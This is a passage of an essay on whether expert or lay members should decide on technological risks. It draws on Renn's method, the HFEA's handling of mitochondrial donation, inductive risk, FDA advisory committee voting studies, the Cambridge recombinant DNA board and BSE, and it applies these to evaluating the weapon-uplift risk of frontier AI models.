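One lay seat can be enough when the aim is to bring in missing information. A single hill farmer advising the ministry could have explained about the grass and the fences without needing a vote. Solver B also improved the group by being in it, without being part of a majority.

A single lay member does little to represent public values or prevent capture by industry. On a committee of eleven, one lay vote changes the result only when the other ten members split evenly, and it cannot stop ten colleagues who all have ties to the same industry. Nor can one person express the disagreements among patients or citizens. If laypeople are meant to decide what is acceptable or to outvote a captured group, they need most of the seats.

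Judging by the Condorcet jury theorem, a lay majority is probably less accurate than an expert one on factual questions. For frontier AI, a lay majority is a reasonable choice for deciding whether a model's usefulness justifies the extra fraud it may enable, but its lower accuracy makes it a poor choice for checking whether the developer measured that fraud correctly.

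## The case for giving experts and lay members different questions

Supporters of expert majorities and supporters of lay majorities agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Others build on that agreement by proposing that experts and laypeople answer different questions. Experts would estimate how likely each outcome is, laypeople would decide whether the benefits justify the risk, and neither would vote on the other's question. This procedure applies Sunstein's distinction between people's values and their errors. A government can set up two bodies, one advising the other, or a single process that puts the questions to different people in turn.

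### Renn's three steps

The German sociologist Ortwin Renn did much to turn the idea into a method. In *Public Participation in Hazard Management*, a study of American citizen panels, Renn, Webler and Johnson found a contrast much like Slovic's. Professionals mostly count expected losses per year, while the public cares more about fairness, control, long-term effects and how fast new technology arrives. So when a committee asks whether a waste site is safe, an engineer may answer a question about expected deaths while a neighbour answers one about fairness, and counting their votes together doesn't settle either question.

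Renn and his colleagues proposed a three-step procedure. First, organisations with a stake in the decision name their concerns and turn them into criteria. Specialists then estimate how each option would perform on each criterion. Finally, a panel of citizens weighs the options, because citizens will live with the benefits and the harms. If a town were choosing between an incinerator and a landfill, local groups might list smoke, groundwater, lorry traffic and cost. Engineers would estimate all four for both sites, and the citizens would decide how much extra traffic they would accept for cleaner water.

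Planners in West Germany used the procedure often. After a first trial in the United States, Renn's team judged its prospects there limited but promising. Renn and Schweizer (2008), in *Inclusive Risk Governance*, later argued more generally that a decision should involve the people who can contribute the relevant knowledge and values.

The procedure partly meets Wynne's complaint that officials define the issue before any expert starts work, because the concerns come first and determine what the experts measure. Only the experts make the estimates, however.

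### A regulator with a lay chair

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which licenses fertility treatment and embryo research in the UK, has worked in a similar way for decades. Parliament created it in 1990 on the advice of the Warnock committee and wrote a lay majority into law. The chair and deputy chair must never have been registered doctors, handled eggs, sperm or embryos outside the body, or commissioned, funded or carried out research that involved such handling. At least a third but fewer than half of the other members must have one of these backgrounds, which means exactly four if there are ten other members.

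Eleven members attended the meeting recorded in HFEA's *January 2017 minutes* (2017), seven lay and four professional. "Lay" has a narrow meaning here, since a geneticist who had never worked with human embryos could count as lay and take the chair. The law also lets people with a direct stake sit on the Authority, and two members at that meeting were legally responsible for licensed clinics. A member with an interest in a particular licence must declare it and normally stay out of that decision.

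Such a body cannot judge by itself whether a new laboratory technique works. For mitochondrial donation, the Authority set up a separate panel of scientists and clinicians.

### Mitochondrial donation, 2010 to 2025

Mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy, carry a little DNA of their own, which children inherit from their mothers. Mutations in this DNA can cause severe and often fatal disease. In maternal spindle transfer, embryologists move the nuclear DNA from the mother's egg into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria. In pronuclear transfer, they do much the same just after fertilisation. In both procedures, they also transfer a small amount of the mother's mitochondrial DNA.

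The law allowed ministers to permit such techniques, and in November 2010 the government received a request to do so. According to *Research into Policy*, a history of the change in the law, the Health Secretary asked the Authority in February 2011 for "expert views" on safety and effectiveness. The panel reported in April 2011, March 2013 and June 2014, and asked for more experiments each time.

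The government put the social and ethical questions to the public separately, through a dialogue that it asked the Authority to run in January 2012. Watermeyer and Rowe (2013), in *Evaluation of the project*, an independent assessment, describe its five parts:

- workshops in Newcastle, Cardiff and London, with about 30 people in each
- two open meetings
- a representative survey of 979 people
- a focus group of seven people affected by mitochondrial disease
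- an open questionnaire that drew 1,836 replies

They rated the workshops highly successful but found some of the survey questions imprecise. Some participants in Cardiff doubted that their views would make any difference.

Parliament legalised both techniques in February 2015, on the understanding that no clinic would use them until the Authority judged them safe enough. The panel's fourth report, HFEA's *Scientific review* (2016), raised a new worry. Three laboratories had grown stem cells from embryos made with these techniques. In most of the cell lines the mother's mitochondrial DNA stayed rare or disappeared, but in five of the 31 lines (one of eight, one of five and three of eighteen) it increased again, sometimes to nearly 100%. Nobody knew why this "reversion" happened or whether it would happen in a fetus, where it could cause the disease that the treatment was meant to prevent.

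The panel nevertheless recommended cautious use, only for women unlikely to benefit from the established alternative of testing embryos and choosing one with few mutations. It also advised clinics to offer prenatal tests and to follow the children's health for years. The Authority accepted the recommendations on 15 December 2016, about two weeks after the panel reported (Law & Religion UK, *“Three-parent babies” in UK from 2017?*, 2016). Newcastle Fertility Centre had the first licence by the following spring (Everett, *HFEA grants first UK licence to carry out mitochondrial donation*, 2017). One of the Authority's committees also decides whether to approve each patient, and it had approved 35 by July 2025 (HFEA, 2025).

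That month, *Mitochondrial Donation in a Reproductive Care Pathway for mtDNA Disease* (2025) reported that 22 women had started or completed pronuclear transfer and had given birth to eight children. All were healthy at birth, with little or no mutant mitochondrial DNA in their blood. *Mitochondrial donation*, a BioNews commentary, gives the highest levels as 16% in blood and 20% in urine, and describes the urine figure as a possible sign of reversion but too low to cause disease. The laboratory embryos had carried over less than 2%. The panel therefore seems to have warned of a real effect, and its restrictions look sensible so far, though eight young children are too few to be sure.

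### Who decided that it was safe enough

The division worked well on the factual question. The panel found a hazard, described how often it appeared and proposed conditions that the Authority could apply. But the panel also did some of the lay members' work.

According to *Scientific and Ethical Issues in Mitochondrial Donation*, the expert panel was given the task of deciding when the techniques had reached an appropriate level of safety. The panel called them "not unsafe" in 2014 and "sufficiently safe to proceed cautiously" in 2016, and neither phrase is a measurement. It had considered advising the Authority to wait until someone understood reversion, but rejected that as "too cautious, especially when the need is real". Embryologists don't know better than other people how much a family's need should count against an unexplained risk to a child. The Authority was free to disagree, but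 it received the science with a recommendation attached, and it adopted the panel's conditions.

David Clancy, a scientist at Lancaster University, made a related point in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to HFEA decision*. A woman with faulty mitochondria could already avoid passing on the disease by using a donor's egg or adopting. The new techniques added the chance of a genetically related child, so anyone who approved them despite the risk must have put a value on having one. Parliament could claim to have done so in 2015, but it did not yet know about the cell lines that reverted.

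Campaigners objected more strongly. In *CGS Urges UK Government Not to Break International Consensus*, the Center for Genetics and Society complained that most respondents to the open questionnaire were against the techniques, and that the Authority had dropped its demand for tests in monkeys after one of the techniques failed in macaques. The complaint about the questionnaire is weak, because anyone could answer it and people with strong views were more likely to. The complaint about the monkey tests is harder to dismiss. There may have been good scientific reasons to drop them, and the panel described them in 2014 as neither critical nor mandatory, but dropping them also changed how much evidence the public could expect before anyone tried the techniques on a human embryo meant for birth. None of the public dialogue's five stated aims mentioned how much evidence to require.

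### The argument from inductive risk

The philosopher Heather Douglas (2000) argues in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that scientists cannot keep values out of their estimates when mistakes would hurt people. Inductive risk, a term from the philosopher Carl Hempel, is the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Evidence never fully removes that chance, so a scientist has to decide how much evidence is enough, and that decision depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

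Suppose a panel uses an animal test to screen 1,000 chemicals, of which 100 cause cancer, and must choose how strong a result has to be before it flags a chemical. Suppose also that a customary rule, which wrongly flags 5% of harmless chemicals, catches half of the dangerous ones. If the test's random errors follow a bell curve, a stricter and a looser rule would give the results below. The last three columns show the total harm, counting each false alarm as one unit and each missed hazard as one, three or ten.

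| Harmless chemicals flagged | False alarms | Missed hazards | Harm if a miss counts as 1 | Harm if a miss counts as 3 | Harm if a miss counts as 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 75 | 84 | 234 | 759 |
| 5% | 45 | 50 | 95 | 195 | 545 |
| 20% | 180 | 21 | 201 | 243 | 390 |

The strict rule does the least harm if a missed carcinogen is no worse than a false alarm, the customary rule if it is three times as bad, and the loose rule if it is ten times as bad. Toxicological data cannot determine that ratio. A panel that uses 5% out of habit is in effect treating a missed carcinogen as a few times worse than a needless restriction, whether or not any member believes that. Using more animals would reduce both kinds of error, but a two-year study of 200 rats cost about $3 million in the 1990s.

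Douglas's example is dioxin, an industrial pollutant. Regulators relied heavily on a 1978 study by Dow Chemical that counted liver tumours in rats. Pathologists re-examined the same slides in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 for the paper industry, and each reading gave different counts. The seven pathologists in 1990 settled their disagreements by majority vote, and their reading led Maine to relax its dioxin limits. Hiding which slides came from dosed rats would not have fully solved the problem, because the livers of rats on the two higher doses were visibly damaged.

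The study also had only 50 female rats at each dose. If the lowest dose caused cancer in an extra 1% of rats, there would be about a 60% chance that none of the 50 developed an extra tumour (0.99^50). An extra 1% in a million people would be 10,000 more cancers. Some scientists concluded from the data that low doses were harmless, and others that the study was too small to detect the harm. Countries that assumed a safe dose set limits about 100 times higher than those in countries that did not, such as the United States.

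### Can experts hand the choice over?

One reply is that scientists should not decide how much evidence is enough. Douglas attributes versions of this view to the philosophers Richard Jeffrey and Ernan McMullin, who held that weighing the consequences of error is not the scientist's job. On this view, a panel would report how strong the evidence is for each chemical, and a lay body would choose the row of the table.

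Douglas answers that scientists make many of the choices before a lay committee sees any results. A pathologist who counts every borderline growth as harmless makes a chemical look safer, and a committee that receives only the final number cannot tell that this happened. She adds that people act on what scientists state as fact, so scientists share responsibility for foreseeable mistakes.

Brian MacGillivray, who writes on risk assessment, has defended the division more recently. He thinks experts should aim only at accuracy and leave values to the analysis of the decision, where everyone can see them. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, concede that his criticisms defeat some versions of the argument from inductive risk, but maintain that research involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve.

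Both sides can be partly right, because experts can hand some of these choices to lay members but not the ones they make without noticing. Pathologists can give two tumour counts, one with the borderline cases and one without, and a lay body can set the acceptable rate of false alarms before the study starts. Douglas also limits her own argument by saying that values may affect how much evidence a scientist demands, but that wanting a result to be true is never evidence for it, and that the consequences of error hardly matter when a scientist is almost certain. The division between expert and lay questions therefore holds best where the evidence is strong, but governments tend to ask for advice when it is not.

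### A model that might help build a weapon

For frontier AI, the expert question might be "How likely is this model to help someone build a biological weapon?" and the lay question "What likelihood is acceptable?" The two questions sound separate, and some expert reports on AI address only the first kind, leaving out policy advice.

Suppose the expert panel gives 100 novices a harmless laboratory task similar to one step in making a pathogen. Fifty are allowed to use the model, and the other fifty only a search engine. Ten succeed with the model and five without it. If the model made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur by chance about 13% of the time. The panel would report no significant effect if its threshold for that probability were 5%, but a warning if it were 20%. If the lay members see only the panel's conclusion, the panel's choice of threshold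 may have decided the matter before they meet.

Estimating the risk of a weapon, rather than help with the task alone, requires more assumptions, such as how many people would try to build one and whether they could manage the other steps. An honest panel might say that releasing the model would raise the yearly chance of an attack by between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. If the lay body has said it would accept an increase of 1 in 10,000 for the sake of medical research, its limit falls inside that range. Someone must then decide whether to act on the lower or upper end, which is a value judgement. The lay body can make that judgement in advance, for example by saying that officials should use the upper end whenever the range is wide.

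Xiyue (2026) proposes a similar division in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*. Citizens' assemblies would say how much risk society is willing to bear, set limits on emergency action in advance, and later review whether institutions had kept to those limits. Specialists would diagnose technical incidents, because assemblies work slowly, usually lack the technical knowledge, and might spread dangerous information if they saw the details.

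Secrecy makes the hidden choices harder to check. Others could reread the dioxin slides, but a public assembly could not safely examine a transcript containing a model's instructions for growing a pathogen. A few lay members with security clearance could sit in on the expert panel and ask how it treated the borderline cases.

The lay body should also choose its limit before the results arrive. If it chooses afterwards, a developer with a finished model and a launch date has a strong incentive to argue that the experts' figure is acceptable, whatever it is.

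## How FDA panel members vote, by background

Breyer and Sunstein's arguments imply that panel members without specialist training will be alarmed by small risks, while supporters of lay majorities expect outsiders to object to things that people in the field have stopped noticing. FDA advisory committees are one of the few places where researchers can test these predictions, because members vote in public and the agency posts a full transcript of each meeting, usually 300 to 500 pages long. The FDA has barely considered secret ballots. In *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees*, Urfalino and Costa (2010) found one short passage in the agency's documents that rejects them, on the grounds that the agency wants to know which expert holds which opinion.

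The transcripts show fairly well which members are cautious. They are much less help in showing whether the cautious members were right.

### Engineers, ethicists and pharmacists on device panels

Maisel-Campbell, Schlessinger and colleagues (2022), in *Voting behavior during FDA Medical Device Advisory Committee panel meetings*, reviewed the transcripts of 49 meetings between January 2011 and June 2016 at which panels advised on whether to approve a device. They counted 526 voting members, some more than once because they sat at several meetings. Physicians made up 75% of these members and biostatisticians 12%. The other 69 (13%) included engineers, epidemiologists, bioethicists, geneticists, pharmacists and optometrists. In all, 361 members voted for approval, 123 voted against and 37 abstained.

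The mixed group's odds of voting against approval were about 2.4 times the physicians' odds. If a physician had a 20% chance of voting against, for example, a member of the mixed group would have about a 37% chance, which is less than twice as high. Because the sample is small, the true odds multiple could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 4.6. Biostatisticians were also more inclined than physicians to vote against approval, but chance could explain the difference.

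Maisel-Campbell and colleagues had expected physicians to be more likely to dissent, and dissenters to talk more. Dissenters did talk more in general, but the mixed group, which voted against devices most often, was an exception. The average member spoke about 1,250 words per meeting. Members of the mixed group spoke about 213 fewer words than physicians, while biostatisticians spoke about 373 more than physicians, so the rest of the panel heard least about the mixed group's reasons.

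The researchers suggest that these members may be unfamiliar with the panel's habit of working towards consensus, or may expect stronger evidence than trials on people can provide. An engineer used to testing a part to destruction a thousand times may find a trial of 200 patients too small. Some may have voted "no" to be safe because they could not follow the clinical discussion. The mixed group may also have reviewed worse devices, since the FDA adds temporary members to suit the product and the statistical model did not adjust for which device was under review. If the agency invites more engineers when a technology is unproven, engineers will vote against more devices even if they are no more cautious than the physicians.

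This result is better evidence about mixed expertise than about lay membership. Nearly everyone in the group was appointed for some specialist knowledge, and the count excludes consumer representatives because they have no vote on device panels. An engineer reviewing a heart pump is clearly an expert member, while a bioethicist may not count as one but is hardly an ordinary citizen. The finding fits the argument for choosing experts who would make different mistakes, but it does not directly support a lay majority.

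The finding that non-physicians are more cautious about devices may not hold for drugs. In *Characteristics and conflicts of interest at Food and Drug Administration Gastrointestinal Drug Advisory Committee*, Khan, Elsolh and colleagues (2021) examined 476 votes between 1998 and 2018 and found that members with medical degrees voted for approval about as often as everyone else. This is weak evidence against the device result, because the study covered a single committee and put statisticians, pharmacists and people with no stated degree into one group. Still, it is a good reason not to assume that non-physicians are generally more cautious.

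On the device panels, each extra meeting a member had attended raised the odds of a vote against approval by about 10%. Maisel-Campbell and colleagues think members learn to spot weaknesses and become more willing to go against a majority. If so, people who serve only once, as citizens chosen by lottery usually do, miss some useful practice.

### Consumer and patient representatives

The best data on lay seats come from the Searle Civil Justice Institute's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2013), which mainly studied members' financial ties. Law students compiled 5,719 individual votes on 416 drugs and biological products from 1997 to 2012. Experts filled about 89% of the voting places, consumer representatives 7% (roughly 400 votes) and patient representatives 4% (roughly 230 votes).

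Consumer representatives had 22% lower odds than experts of voting for approval, and patient representatives had 34% higher odds. Because these figures compare votes on different drugs, the researchers also compared members voting on the same drug, leaving out unanimous votes because those cannot show a difference. The gaps widened, with consumer representatives' odds 43% below the experts' and patient representatives' odds more than double the experts'. If an expert had an even chance of voting "yes" on a drug, a consumer representative would have about a 36% chance and a patient representative about a 69% chance.

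Consumer and patient representatives differ from experts in opposite directions, and the differences roughly cancel out, so lay members are not generally more or less cautious than experts. Using the same figures, one consumer representative and one patient representative would together cast 1.05 "yes" votes on average, compared with 1 for two experts. The usual arrangement of one seat each therefore has very little effect on the average tally, though it could still change what the panel discusses.

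The simplest explanation is that the two groups have different stakes. Someone who speaks for people with a serious disease knows what another three years without a treatment would mean for them, while consumer groups tend to spend their time on products that turned out to be harmful. The two groups may agree on how large a risk is and differ only in how much of it they would accept. Sunstein's worry about vividness could also apply, but vividness would have to push votes in both directions, because a patient may find the disease easier to picture than the side effect.

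Neither group consists only of laypeople. The researchers sorted members by the seat they held, and the FDA often gives consumer seats to people with technical training. The 2013 figures therefore measure the effect of being appointed to speak for a group, whatever the appointee knows. In *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, Cooper and Golec (2019) later found stronger evidence that votes depend on characteristics such as a member's level of expertise than that they depend on financial ties.

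### What other members think of them

Lakshmanan (1990), in *An Empirical Argument for Nontechnical Public Members on Advisory Committees*, sent two surveys to members of FDA committees when most consumer members had no vote. Respondents scored statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statement that members without technical training hinder the process and should be excluded averaged 2.0 across 61 answers, and 2.1 among technical members. The scores varied enough that a few respondents must have agreed strongly, but most did not.

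Opinion was closer to neutral on whether safety is "pretty much a question of technical fact". The average was 2.6 in both surveys (59 and 66 answers), where 3 is neutral. Committee chairs leaned the other way, averaging 3.6 and 3.3. Members said they try to put themselves in the patient's shoes, but they disagreed about how well technical people do this. Technical members rated technical people 3.6 and 3.8 on it, while consumer members rated them 2.8 and 2.5.

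The surveys are small, and some of the groups are tiny, with only four consumer members answering each of the last two questions. The statement about excluding nontechnical members also combines two questions, so respondents who found them a nuisance but wanted to keep them had no good answer. Lakshmanan acknowledges in a footnote that another survey, of drug committees, had pointed the other way. At most, the results show that specialists who had worked with nontechnical members usually tolerated them and often found them useful, but not that the advice improved.

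In a survey of more than 400 FDA committee members cited by the Federation of American Scientists, 48% wanted a patient representative and a consumer representative on every committee. In 30 interviews that the federation conducted in 2024, some members who were neither physicians nor scientists said they had known nothing about statistical analysis or trial design when they joined. The FDA trained most of them only in ethics and conflict-of-interest rules. The agency could therefore narrow part of the gap between lay and expert members fairly cheaply with more training.

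In 1992, the Institute of Medicine argued that patients and consumers did not need reserved seats because they could testify. On the device panels, testimony seems to be a poor substitute for a seat. Voting members asked questions during the public hearing at only 10 of the 49 meetings, and they questioned a patient at only two of those. Their other questions went to physicians or professional societies, often to clear up a speaker's financial ties.

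### Voting in turn and voting together

Until the summer of 2007, committee members voted aloud, one after another, and many gave their reasons, so the last to vote already knew what most of the others thought. Urfalino and Costa looked at 38 votes on drug questions from January 2005 to July 2007 and found that 17 of them (45%) were unanimous. At a 2005 meeting about the label of the drug formoterol, one member changed his vote from "no" to "yes" because his colleagues had voiced the same reservation he had. He may have given in, or he may have decided that he could agree now that the reservation was on record.

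Voting aloud also let members answer slightly different questions. When a committee considered in 2005 whether the painkiller Vioxx could return to the market, one member voted "yes" but only for children, and another voted "yes" but at a lower dose. The FDA had not asked about either condition, but both votes were counted as "yes".

The FDA then told its committees to vote simultaneously, at first by a show of hands and later by pressing buttons, and to explain their votes afterwards. It worried that a run of similar votes might sway later voters.

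Newham and Midjord's *Herd Behavior in FDA Committees* (2018) drew on more than ten thousand votes. Their later paper, *Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (2019), used the FDA's switch from sequential to simultaneous voting to estimate how often panel members had followed earlier votes. In its model, some members rely only on their private reading of the evidence, while others also treat the votes already cast as evidence. About half of the members were willing to vote against their own assessment if the earlier votes pointed the other way, but they did so in only about 9% of sequential votes. On a panel of eleven, that is about one vote per question.

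Even one copied vote matters more than it seems to, because the Condorcet jury theorem assumes independent votes and a copied vote adds only the appearance of agreement. A lay member on a panel of specialists has an obvious reason to copy, but the estimates above do not separate lay members from experts.

Some evidence complicates the idea that panel members follow one another's votes. Urfalino and Costa thought that most unanimous votes reflected real agreement among the experts, since closely divided votes were rare. Broniatowski and Magee (2013), in *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior on Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees?*, studied a panel on heart and circulatory devices between 1997 and 2005 and found that members whose seats made them speak later were more often in the minority, even at meetings where everyone voted at once. If later speakers simply followed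 earlier ones, they should have been in the minority less often. But the sample included only votes that had a minority, so it left out any unanimous votes that resulted from members following one another.

*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* offers another explanation for the effect of the 2007 change, which is that members who can wait to see how others vote have little reason to question them beforehand. It covers 563 meetings between 1999 and 2016, during which the share of unanimous votes fell from about 45% before the change to 26% after it. Adjusting for differences between the meetings shrinks the fall, to 32%. After the change, the share of questions that members addressed to each other by name rose from 8% to about 10%, and quieter members contributed more to the discussion. The meetings also ranged over more topics. (Software measured this by placing words as points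 in space, with similar meanings close together, and calculating how widely each meeting's words were spread.) The wider discussion accounted for about half of the fall in unanimity.

In the same analysis, committees with more professions covered a wider range of topics, as did those with a larger share of consumer representatives. The first result is solid, but the second is only weakly significant. The share of patient representatives made no clear difference.

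### What the FDA did with the votes

Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, reviewed all 409 meetings of the FDA's human drug committees from 2010 to 2021. The FDA acted in line with 262 (88%) of the 298 votes they could match with a decision. By November 2022, it had approved 142 of the 147 new drugs that a committee supported (97%) but had declined only 40 of the 60 that a committee opposed (67%).

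One year after the vote, the FDA's decisions matched positive and negative panel votes about equally often, at 85% and 88%. Agreement with negative votes fell later, as the FDA approved many of the drugs that panels had voted against. Drugs approved after a positive vote typically waited 74 days for approval, while those approved after a negative vote typically waited 700 days, long enough for a company to run another trial.

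The FDA rarely asked the committee whether the new evidence had changed its mind. It did so for six drugs that had failed the first time, and in each case the committee voted "yes" at the second meeting and the FDA approved the drug. The FDA overruled committees more plainly when it approved the cancer drugs selinexor and olaparib before trial results came in, though committees had advised it to wait for those results.

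High agreement between the committees and the FDA is also weaker evidence of influence than it looks. Daval and colleagues point out that the committees may persuade the FDA or only predict what it was going to do anyway, and that the agency may set up a committee to get the answer it wants. The votes are at least easy for officials to use, because the agency writes the questions.

Daval and colleagues did not separate the votes of consumer and patient representatives from those of experts, so their figures cannot show whether the FDA discounts a majority that depends on lay votes. Such majorities are probably uncommon. On a panel of ten experts and two laypeople, the lay votes can change the outcome only when the experts are within two votes of each other and both laypeople vote the same way. Voting records from 1997 to 2012 suggest that consumer and patient representatives often vote differently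 from each other.

### Whether more "no" votes mean better detection

A member who votes "no" more often will catch more dangerous products even without any special insight. Suppose a panel sees 100 devices, 10 of them dangerous, and a typical physician votes against six of the dangerous ones and 18 of the 90 good ones. A colleague whose odds of voting "no" are 2.4 times as high on every device, good or bad, would vote against about eight dangerous devices and 33 good ones. The two extra catches justify the 15 extra false alarms only if missing a dangerous device is roughly eight times as bad as blocking a good one. Readers cannot tell from the vote count alone whether a member who votes "no" more often has noticed real faults or is simply stricter with every device.

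Panel members may vote "no" because they fear blame, even if they have noticed no faults in the product. Midjord, Rodríguez Barraquer and Valasek (2014), in *Over-Caution of Large Committees of Experts*, model a committee whose members want the right decision but also fear disgrace if they back a product that goes wrong. A single vote rarely decides the outcome in a large committee, so the fear of blame can easily outweigh the wish to be right. Consumer representatives may feel this fear more strongly than most, because the groups that nominated them would remember a vote for a drug that turned out to be dangerous, as Vioxx did. Patient representatives may expect more blame for keeping a drug from people who need it.

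The 2007 voting change provides the closest thing to a test. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* tracked the new drugs that the FDA approved after committees recommended them. It recorded which drugs later left the market over safety or effectiveness, and which received a boxed warning, the FDA's most prominent safety warning, only after they were on sale.

| New drugs | Voting in turn | Voting together |
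|---|---|---|
| Committee recommended approval | 78 of 116 (67%) | 155 of 215 (72%) |
| Later withdrawn or discontinued | 6 of 70 (9%) | 5 of 145 (3%) |
| Boxed warning added after launch | 14 of 43 (33%) | 6 of 68 (9%) |

Committees recommended approval slightly more often after the change, and fewer of the drugs had problems. If the committees caused the improvement, they did it without becoming more cautious, which suggests that better discussion helps more than additional "no" votes. Canen and Iaryczower's *Innovation Adoption by Committee* is consistent with this. It estimates from the transcripts that deliberation makes FDA committees significantly more accurate. The quiet engineers on the device panels therefore look like a missed opportunity, because anything they had noticed could have informed their colleagues' votes.

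The improvement may have had other causes. Every committee switched at the same time, so no group kept the old method for comparison, and the FDA tightened its conflict-of-interest rules in the same period. There had also been less time for problems with the newer drugs to emerge when the researchers counted. Withdrawals were so few that a fall of this size could easily be due to chance. The fall in boxed warnings is too large for that, but part of it may have happened because the FDA was putting more of the warnings on at the start. The denominators in the table imply that 27 of the 70 earlier drugs already had a boxed warning when they went on sale, compared with 77 of the 145 later ones. Perhaps committees had raised the dangers, or the agency had become warier after Vioxx.

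The Searle Civil Justice Institute also describes research by Susan Moffitt on new drugs between 1986 and 2009. Drugs that went to a committee before approval were less likely to have later safety problems than those that did not. This reflects well on the panels, since the FDA tends to send them its harder cases. Later safety problems were more likely when the committee included members with financial ties to drug companies, but these findings don't settle whether a panel needs more experts or more lay members.

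None of this research matches each member's vote with what later happened to the product. The Searle Civil Justice Institute planned to compare votes with the FDA's final decisions and with share price movements, but the votes partly influence those decisions, and share price movements mostly reflect what investors had expected. The harder problem is that a rejected drug leaves no safety record, so nobody can tell whether the rejection was right. The 20 new drugs that the FDA approved after a negative vote offer a partial way around this. If they later had more withdrawals and warnings than drugs the committee supported, the members who voted "no" had probably noticed a real problem, and the transcripts would show who they were. But many of the 20 were approved on better evidence than the committee had seen. A fair comparison would use only the rest of the 20, and there may be too few of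 them to support a conclusion.

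## Which bodies noticed risks that others missed

FDA votes show which panel members are cautious, but seldom whether they were right. Some older disputes over technology are easier to judge because decades have passed and the feared harm has either occurred or not. They also show that catching a risk takes three separate skills: identifying the hazard, estimating how likely it is, and pressing the point until officials act. Forecasting contests test only the second.

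### Cambridge and recombinant DNA, 1976–77

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, usually into the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Some of them worried that an altered bacterium might carry a gene for cancer or a toxin out of the laboratory. In February 1975 they met at Asilomar in California and agreed that experiments likely to be more hazardous should have stronger containment. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned this into guidelines in June 1976, with four levels of laboratory containment from P1 to P4.

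Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) wanted to do P3 work in Cambridge, Massachusetts. After two public hearings, the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, and asked for a review board. The city manager, James Sullivan, had to choose its members, and in his letter for the City of Cambridge (1976) he explained why he had rejected two other designs. He thought a board of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens would split into camps, each trying to win over the neutrals. He rejected a board of biologists because the biologists were the ones who disagreed, and he doubted that he could find any without a settled view.

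Sullivan appointed nine residents instead. Three worked in health: the city's health commissioner, a doctor certified in infectious diseases, and a public health nurse. The others were a structural engineer, a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board, a businessman who had been mayor, a former city councillor, a member of a neighbourhood committee, and Sheldon Krimsky, an academic at Tufts University. None did recombinant DNA research, so the board was mostly laypeople. Because Sullivan chose the members, they were not a random sample.

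The board had to determine whether P3 research might harm public health in the city, and it could hire consultants and ask the universities for their laboratory plans. In January 1977 it recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with extra conditions. It wanted the universities to test their bacteria for antibiotic resistance and monitor whether the bacteria survived in laboratory workers' guts. The National Library of Medicine notes that the city's rules also went beyond the federal ones by requiring safety training and seats for laboratory technicians on the committees that oversaw the work. Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that the council ratified the recommendations that February.

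Nobody has traced an outbreak to recombinant DNA research in the half-century since the Cambridge board's review. The NIH began relaxing its guidelines within a few years, and most of the experiments that alarmed Cambridge are now routine. The federal scientists and the board, which added to their rules, had therefore both overestimated the danger. Neither mistake did much harm, since the research was delayed for about seven months and the extra conditions were inexpensive to meet.

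The board noticed that technicians would be harmed first if the scientists were wrong, and it gave them a say that the federal rules had not. Biologists had already named the hazard before Asilomar, and according to The Harvard Crimson, Harvard's student newspaper, the board took its extra conditions from the reports of other groups that had studied the question. The board also learned enough to be credible. George Wald and Matthew Meselson, Harvard scientists on opposite sides of the dispute, both told the paper that its work had impressed them.

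### Mad cow disease, 1986–96

Mad cow disease, or bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), destroys the brains of cattle. British government vets identified it in November 1986. It had spread through cattle feed made partly from the remains of other cattle. The government's advisers had to judge whether people could catch it from beef.

In 1988 the British government sought advice on BSE from four eminent scientists: Richard Southwood, an Oxford zoologist, who led the group, and a virologist, a neurologist and a veterinary scientist. They were experts in neighbouring fields, and none had specialised in spongiform diseases. At their first meeting, in June, they advised the government to destroy the carcasses of sick cattle, which until then could legally go into human food. Agriculture ministry officials had not secured this important measure in the year and a half since the disease was discovered.

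The committee judged the likelihood of harm to people less well. In its February 1989 report, it called the risk to humans remote, largely because people had eaten sheep with a similar disease, scrapie, for two centuries without apparent harm. It added that the implications would be extremely serious if this assessment was wrong. It also advised manufacturers to keep certain cattle offal out of baby food, but did not advise this for other food. That November, ministers banned the riskiest offal, including brain and spinal cord, from all human food.

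On 20 March 1996 the British government announced that ten people, most of them young, had a new form of Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, and that BSE was the most likely cause. The new form has since killed 178 people in the UK.

The BSE Inquiry, under the judge Lord Phillips, reported in October 2000. It found that ministers and officials had not lied, but had reassured the public too much because they were anxious to avoid a food scare. For years they repeated the Southwood committee's provisional conclusion as if it were established fact, and usually left out the warning that came with it. The inquiry also criticised the committee for not explaining why offal that was unfit for babies was acceptable for adults.

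A lay member might well have asked that question, since any parent reading the report could have. The inquiry favoured lay members on expert committees partly because they would keep the advice focused on what worried the public. It also thought that departments should not ask scientists to choose between policies when the choice depended on matters outside their expertise. However, the case for lay members here is an inference, because no committee with a substantial lay membership examined the same evidence.

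People outside the committees had also identified the hazard. In June 1988 Tim Holt, a young doctor, and Julie Phillips, a dietitian, warned in the *British Medical Journal* that infected cattle could not be recognised until they fell ill, and argued for keeping cattle brain out of food. Richard Lacey, a microbiologist at Leeds University, went further in 1990, calling for the slaughter of every infected herd and saying that Britain could lose a generation of people. He was right that the disease could reach humans, which the government's advisers thought very unlikely, but his worst case was too high by several orders of magnitude. Even in 2000, with dozens of human cases to work from, epidemiologists' estimates of the eventual total ranged from 63 to 136,000.

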